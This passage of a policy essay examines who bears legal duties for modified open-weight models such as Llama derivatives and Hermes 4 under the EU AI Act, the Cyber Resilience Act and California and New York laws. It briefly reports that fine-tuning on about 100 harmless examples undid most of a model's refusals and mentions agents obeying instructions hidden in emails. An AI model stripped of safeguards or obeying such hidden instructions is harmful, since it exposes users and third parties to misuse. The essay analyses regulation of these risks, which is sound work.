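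| Modification | Operations | Limit | How far below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 examples of 1,000 tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 50 million times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5,000 times |
| Hermes 4 405B, all training | at most 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | about 20 times |

The last row is calculated as if Nous Research's processors ran at their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic throughout, which never happens in practice, so the real gap is wider. The Llama model that Nous started from took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train by the six-operations rule, well above the threshold for systemic risk. Nous deliberately made the model refuse less, but still has no provider duties under the one-third rule.

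If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original posed systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. Fine-tuning the small Llama on a billion tokens would still use only about 1/700 of the lower limit. A modifier who crosses the limit generally has to document only the modification, but must also take on the testing and incident reporting if the original posed systemic risk.

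The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission considers a model fine-tuned by its original developer to be part of the same model. Meta would therefore have to answer for a small change to its own model, even though an outsider who made the same change would not.

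The amount of computing used is a reasonable proxy for how much a model has learned, but a poor one for how safe it still is. Guo and colleagues undid most of a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples, a job similar to the one in the first row of the table. In principle, the Commission's guidelines could cover such cases, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so a hobbyist who removes refusals probably won't count as a provider under this part of the Act.

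### What the original developer still owes

Providers of models that came out before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the threshold for systemic risk, so Meta may have to evaluate it and deal with its risks three years after publishing it, even though the company now works on Muse. That would be the clearest legal duty anyone has towards a closed model line, but it wouldn't extend to repairing thousands of derivatives.

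The deadline also gives developers a reason to withdraw old models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) quotes a notice on Hugging Face that Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 had been deprecated, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". Withdrawing a model doesn't improve the copies that other people hold, and it is unclear whether it ends the provider's duties.

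Companies that build a derivative into a product have separate duties under the Act. Since August 2026, these companies have had to make clear to people when they are dealing with an AI system. Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will follow in 2027 and 2028. A company that used a Llama derivative to screen applicants would have to check the whole system, whoever made the model.

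### Could a model fork have a steward?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, has a role called "open-source software steward", designed for organisations like the Linux Foundation. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the definition of a steward as a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and ensures its viability. The European Commission lists a steward's main duties as having a cybersecurity policy, cooperating with authorities, and reporting serious incidents and flaws that attackers are already using. Stewards don't face administrative fines.

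This would suit OpenTofu or Valkey well. A model fork has a harder time meeting the definition:

- **Source code.** The software must have openly shared source code, and weights are not obviously source code. Ai2's Olmo, with its public data and training code, is a better candidate than Llama.
- **Licence.** Anyone must be free to use, modify and redistribute the software, which rules out Llama's terms.
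- **Legal form.** A loose group of volunteers isn't a legal person, though a foundation could take the project in.
- **Kind of fault.** The Act is about cybersecurity. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email might have a vulnerability in this sense, but a chatbot that explains how to make a poison probably doesn't.

A foundation could more easily be the steward of the software around a model, such as a program that runs the model or filters its answers. The Commission may still clarify how the rules apply to models. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has said later guidance could cover the overlap with the AI Act.

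The Cyber Resilience Act's rules for manufacturers could do more to support forks. From December 2027, a company that sells software for customers to install must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years and check the free components it includes. The law firm CMS writes that it makes little legal difference whether a business builds in a public model or a commercial service. A company that ships a Llama derivative inside its product would then have a reason to pay someone to maintain it, much as Terraform's new licence gave Spacelift a reason to pay for OpenTofu. The Act generally doesn't cover software that runs only on the seller's servers, which would exclude many chatbots.

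The Act also has a more suitable test for modifications, based on whether a change alters the product's purpose, security risks or compliance with the rules, regardless of how much computing it took. A similar test in the AI Act could cover fine-tuning that uses little computing but removes safeguards, though someone would have to measure the change.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the law defines a developer by the computing that person has used or intends to use, so the better reading is that the original developer's computing doesn't count towards a modifier's total. On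 that reading, a small change to a huge model isn't enough. Hermes 4 used about 1/170 of the threshold, even at the upper estimate.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the revenue threshold. Neither law is likely to cover a volunteer fork or even a fairly large company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

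### What a hosting site can do

Hugging Face can delete a model, stop running it for visitors, put a warning on its page, or make people log in and accept terms before downloading it. It is under little legal pressure to use these powers, because the European Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the site. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a site that knowingly leaves such content up can lose its protection from liability, but an uncensored chatbot is seldom illegal in itself.

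A site that runs a model has a weaker claim to be a neutral host than one that only stores the model's files. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that Hugging Face could arguably count as the provider of some systems when visitors try a model through the site's own interface.

Reports from users haven't helped much so far. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions on Hugging Face that alleged breaches of the AI Act. One person had started ten of them, and other users had reported that person for spam in three.

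NVIDIA, which has its own models to promote, may soon own Hugging Face. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced a deal worth about $12.9 billion and promised that the site would support models from every developer. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the sale is still on schedule. If NVIDIA adopted stricter rules for derivative models, they would affect most of the field at once, and rival developers might reasonably worry that a competitor had written them.

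### Why nobody can recall a published model

Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall works for a model on the company's own servers because the company can switch it off. The provider of an open-weight model can delete its own upload but can only ask others to delete theirs.

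A weights file has no connection to its maker. It doesn't update automatically, and anyone who has a copy can run it offline without the maker's permission. A hosting site can block exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint. A licence can require people to delete their copies, but nobody can check whether they have.

A withdrawal can still reduce use. Companies with lawyers will usually stop offering the model, and casual users may not look for another copy. Withdrawal has the least effect on people who want the model because it is dangerous.

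### Should volunteers have duties?

The person who modifies a model is often the only one who can notice what changed. The Commission justifies its rule for large modifications partly by saying that the original provider can't foresee their effect on risk, and the same is true of a modification that uses little compute but strips out refusals. Basic checks take little effort, and a popular derivative can reach thousands of people who don't know how to test it.

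But a legal duty would mostly burden careful people. Someone who sets out to remove safeguards can avoid it by publishing under a false name from another country. A volunteer who repairs a fault in an old Llama model might become legally responsible for a model they didn't make, while one who noticed the fault and did nothing would not. That would discourage the repairs a fork needs. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this problem for software by exempting individuals who offer a free version.

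Duties can also lead developers to publish statements instead of running tests. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that only 0.033% of the descriptions on Hugging Face mention the AI Act. Most of the mentions on model pages claim compliance or assign responsibility, often to the user, without explaining how anyone complied.

Money and reach seem better grounds for a duty than the amount of computing. A company that sells a derivative can afford to test it. For everyone else, Hugging Face could ask on its upload form which model the derivative came from, whether the maker tested its refusals and what the result was. Makers could answer "not tested" for a new upload, but the site could require a test once a derivative passed, say, 100,000 downloads a month. That threshold would spare nearly all volunteers, and the site could run the test itself if the maker had disappeared.
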